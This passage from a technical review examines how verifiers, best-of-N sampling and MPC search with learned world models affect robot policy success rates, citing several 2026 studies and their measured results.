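*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly found that using a compact verifier to choose between two candidates raised the success rate by 3.5 points and increased median delay by 5.4%. GPT-5 and GPT-6 were much slower and no better as verifiers, although they did not receive the robot's wrist-camera images.

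A developer can also train the policy on the verifier's choices. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) draws eight candidates and executes a weighted average of them. A candidate that scores one standard deviation below the best gets about 1/28 of the best candidate's weight. This averaging is one MPPI update with a verifier in place of rollouts.

On 40 simulated tasks, the averaging raised success from 54.1% to 76.4%. The team then ran ten attempts per task and trained the policy on the averaged actions from the successful ones. With one candidate and no verifier, the new policy succeeded in 70.6% of episodes, keeping about three-quarters of the gain. With eight candidates and the verifier, it reached 82.3%. Training on the original policy's own successes, without a verifier, gave only 63.7%.

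The team deliberately started from a partly trained policy, which left plenty of room to improve. A policy with twice as much training improved only from 83.2% to 86.2% with one candidate.

### How much of the available gain a verifier captures

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured the limit set by verifier quality. They ran Cosmos Policy, which outputs each action chunk with a predicted image of its result, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks.

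They first ran up to 16 complete episodes from each starting scene. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% with one run to 68.3% with two, 71.4% with four, 74.7% with eight and 77.4% with 16. If every scene were equally hard, the repeated-sampling formula would give 87% with two runs and 98% with four.

They then saved 48 moments from recorded episodes, drew 16 candidate chunks at each, and carried out every candidate in the simulator. The same policy finished each episode. A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time, and always choosing the best candidate would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. None of the three scores they tested beat the random choice:

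- The model's own value estimate reached 66.7%.
- A vision-language model that judged progress from the images also reached 66.7%.
- The similarity between the current and predicted images gave 68.8%.

At 42 of the 48 moments, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed, so no verifier could have changed the result. At the other six, 18% of the candidates succeeded on average. Six moments are too few to rank the scores reliably. A larger test with 64 moments gave similar results, with success rates of 50.2% for a random choice, 51.6% for the model's value estimate and 59.4% for the best candidate.

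DiVeR's better results on similar kitchen tasks may come partly from its training data, since its verifier learned from successes and failures on the same tasks. Yuan and colleagues did not fit their scores to such outcomes. Their study also used a different policy, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the verifier.

When a verifier judges predicted outcomes, a better world model can also help. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) kept the candidates and the success estimator fixed and only made the world model's predictions follow the actions more faithfully. Average success rose by 8.4 points on a two-armed robot.

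### Who scores the candidates in MPC

An MPC planner uses its scores both to choose a plan and to guide the next round of sampling, whereas a robot that picks the best of N actions from a fixed policy can only choose among the actions the policy proposes.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated the two uses by running CEM on released latent world models and then executing every candidate from the final iteration in the simulator. The small search used 5 iterations of 64 samples, and the large one 30 iterations of 300. The table gives percentages of 144 episodes for a model called JEPA-WM. The "random candidate" column is the average success rate of the final candidates.

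| Task and search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds | Success with one plan | Success with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |

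After the large search, the top-scored candidate was no better than a random one, because the search had already used the score to move the whole batch towards good plans. On Push-T, the small search rarely found a successful plan, a problem that a better final choice could not have fixed.

The source of the scoring errors also differed between tasks. When Zhang and Li scored the states that candidates actually reached instead of the predicted states, most of the ranking error disappeared on PointMaze, but most of it remained on Push-T. A perfect dynamics model would therefore barely improve the final choice on Push-T, because latent distance ranks even the actual outcomes poorly.

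The two approaches can be combined. *PILOT* (2026) starts CEM from a plan proposed by a VLA, much as Fu and Ning started it from a plan learned by imitation.

### Correcting mistakes, and the time available

A wrong answer from a language model wastes only compute if a reliable verifier rejects it. A robot cannot take back an action, but it can observe the result and replan. In Zhang and Li's small searches, replanning after every five environment steps instead of once per episode raised success by 28 points on PointMaze and 24 on Push-T.

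Replanning also used six times as much search in total as planning once. With the same total search, a single Push-T plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning with small searches. Frequent replanning is therefore not always the best use of a fixed search budget.

A language model can spend minutes on a hard question, or longer if the user will wait. VLAs that sample and check take a few hundred milliseconds per decision, which suits slow object manipulation. Khazoom and colleagues' humanoid planner ran at 90 to 200 Hz, so 650 ms of sampling and checking would last at least 58 of its planning cycles.

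### The shape of the curve

DiVeR gains 0.5 to 2.3 points with each doubling of candidates from 4 up to 32, roughly logarithmic growth. Cosmos Policy gains about 3 to 4 points with each doubling of the number of repeated whole episodes. Over such short ranges, a logarithmic curve looks much like the middle of the sigmoid that Jones measured in Hex. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so logarithmic growth must eventually stop. CEM on LeWorldModel levels off earlier, mostly by 32 to 64 samples with 30 iterations.

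A better proposal can improve performance more than drawing more samples. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a baseline that sampled actions and scored them in the true simulator improved by 8 to 14 points when given 16 samples instead of 8. The paper's planner, which optimises a single proposal in a learned world model, beat the 16-sample baseline by 10 and 22 points in two of three sets of tests and trailed it by 7 in the third.

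### What transfers to control

The slowdown from unequal difficulty should transfer to robot policies, because some starting states are much harder than others for any controller. The need to compare a verifier with a random choice should also transfer, as should the option of training a policy on the results of search. The pass@k formula can describe the chance that a batch of candidates contains a good one, if the candidates are independent. It does not describe success on a physical robot, which usually gets one attempt at a task.

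*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) concludes that using compute for reasoning and verification at test time can bring larger gains than scaling policy training alone. DiVeR and RoboMonkey support the weaker claim that a verifier can improve a trained policy. Neither varies the policy's training compute, so they do not show how much training compute test-time compute can replace, as the Hex results do.

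The advice to train a smaller model on more data is the least certain to carry over to MPC. A smaller world model would leave a planner time for more rollouts but make them less accurate. When a question has an exact test, a weaker language model produces more wrong answers, but the test still rejects them. In MPC, the world model helps score plans as well as simulate them, so shrinking it can also weaken the check.
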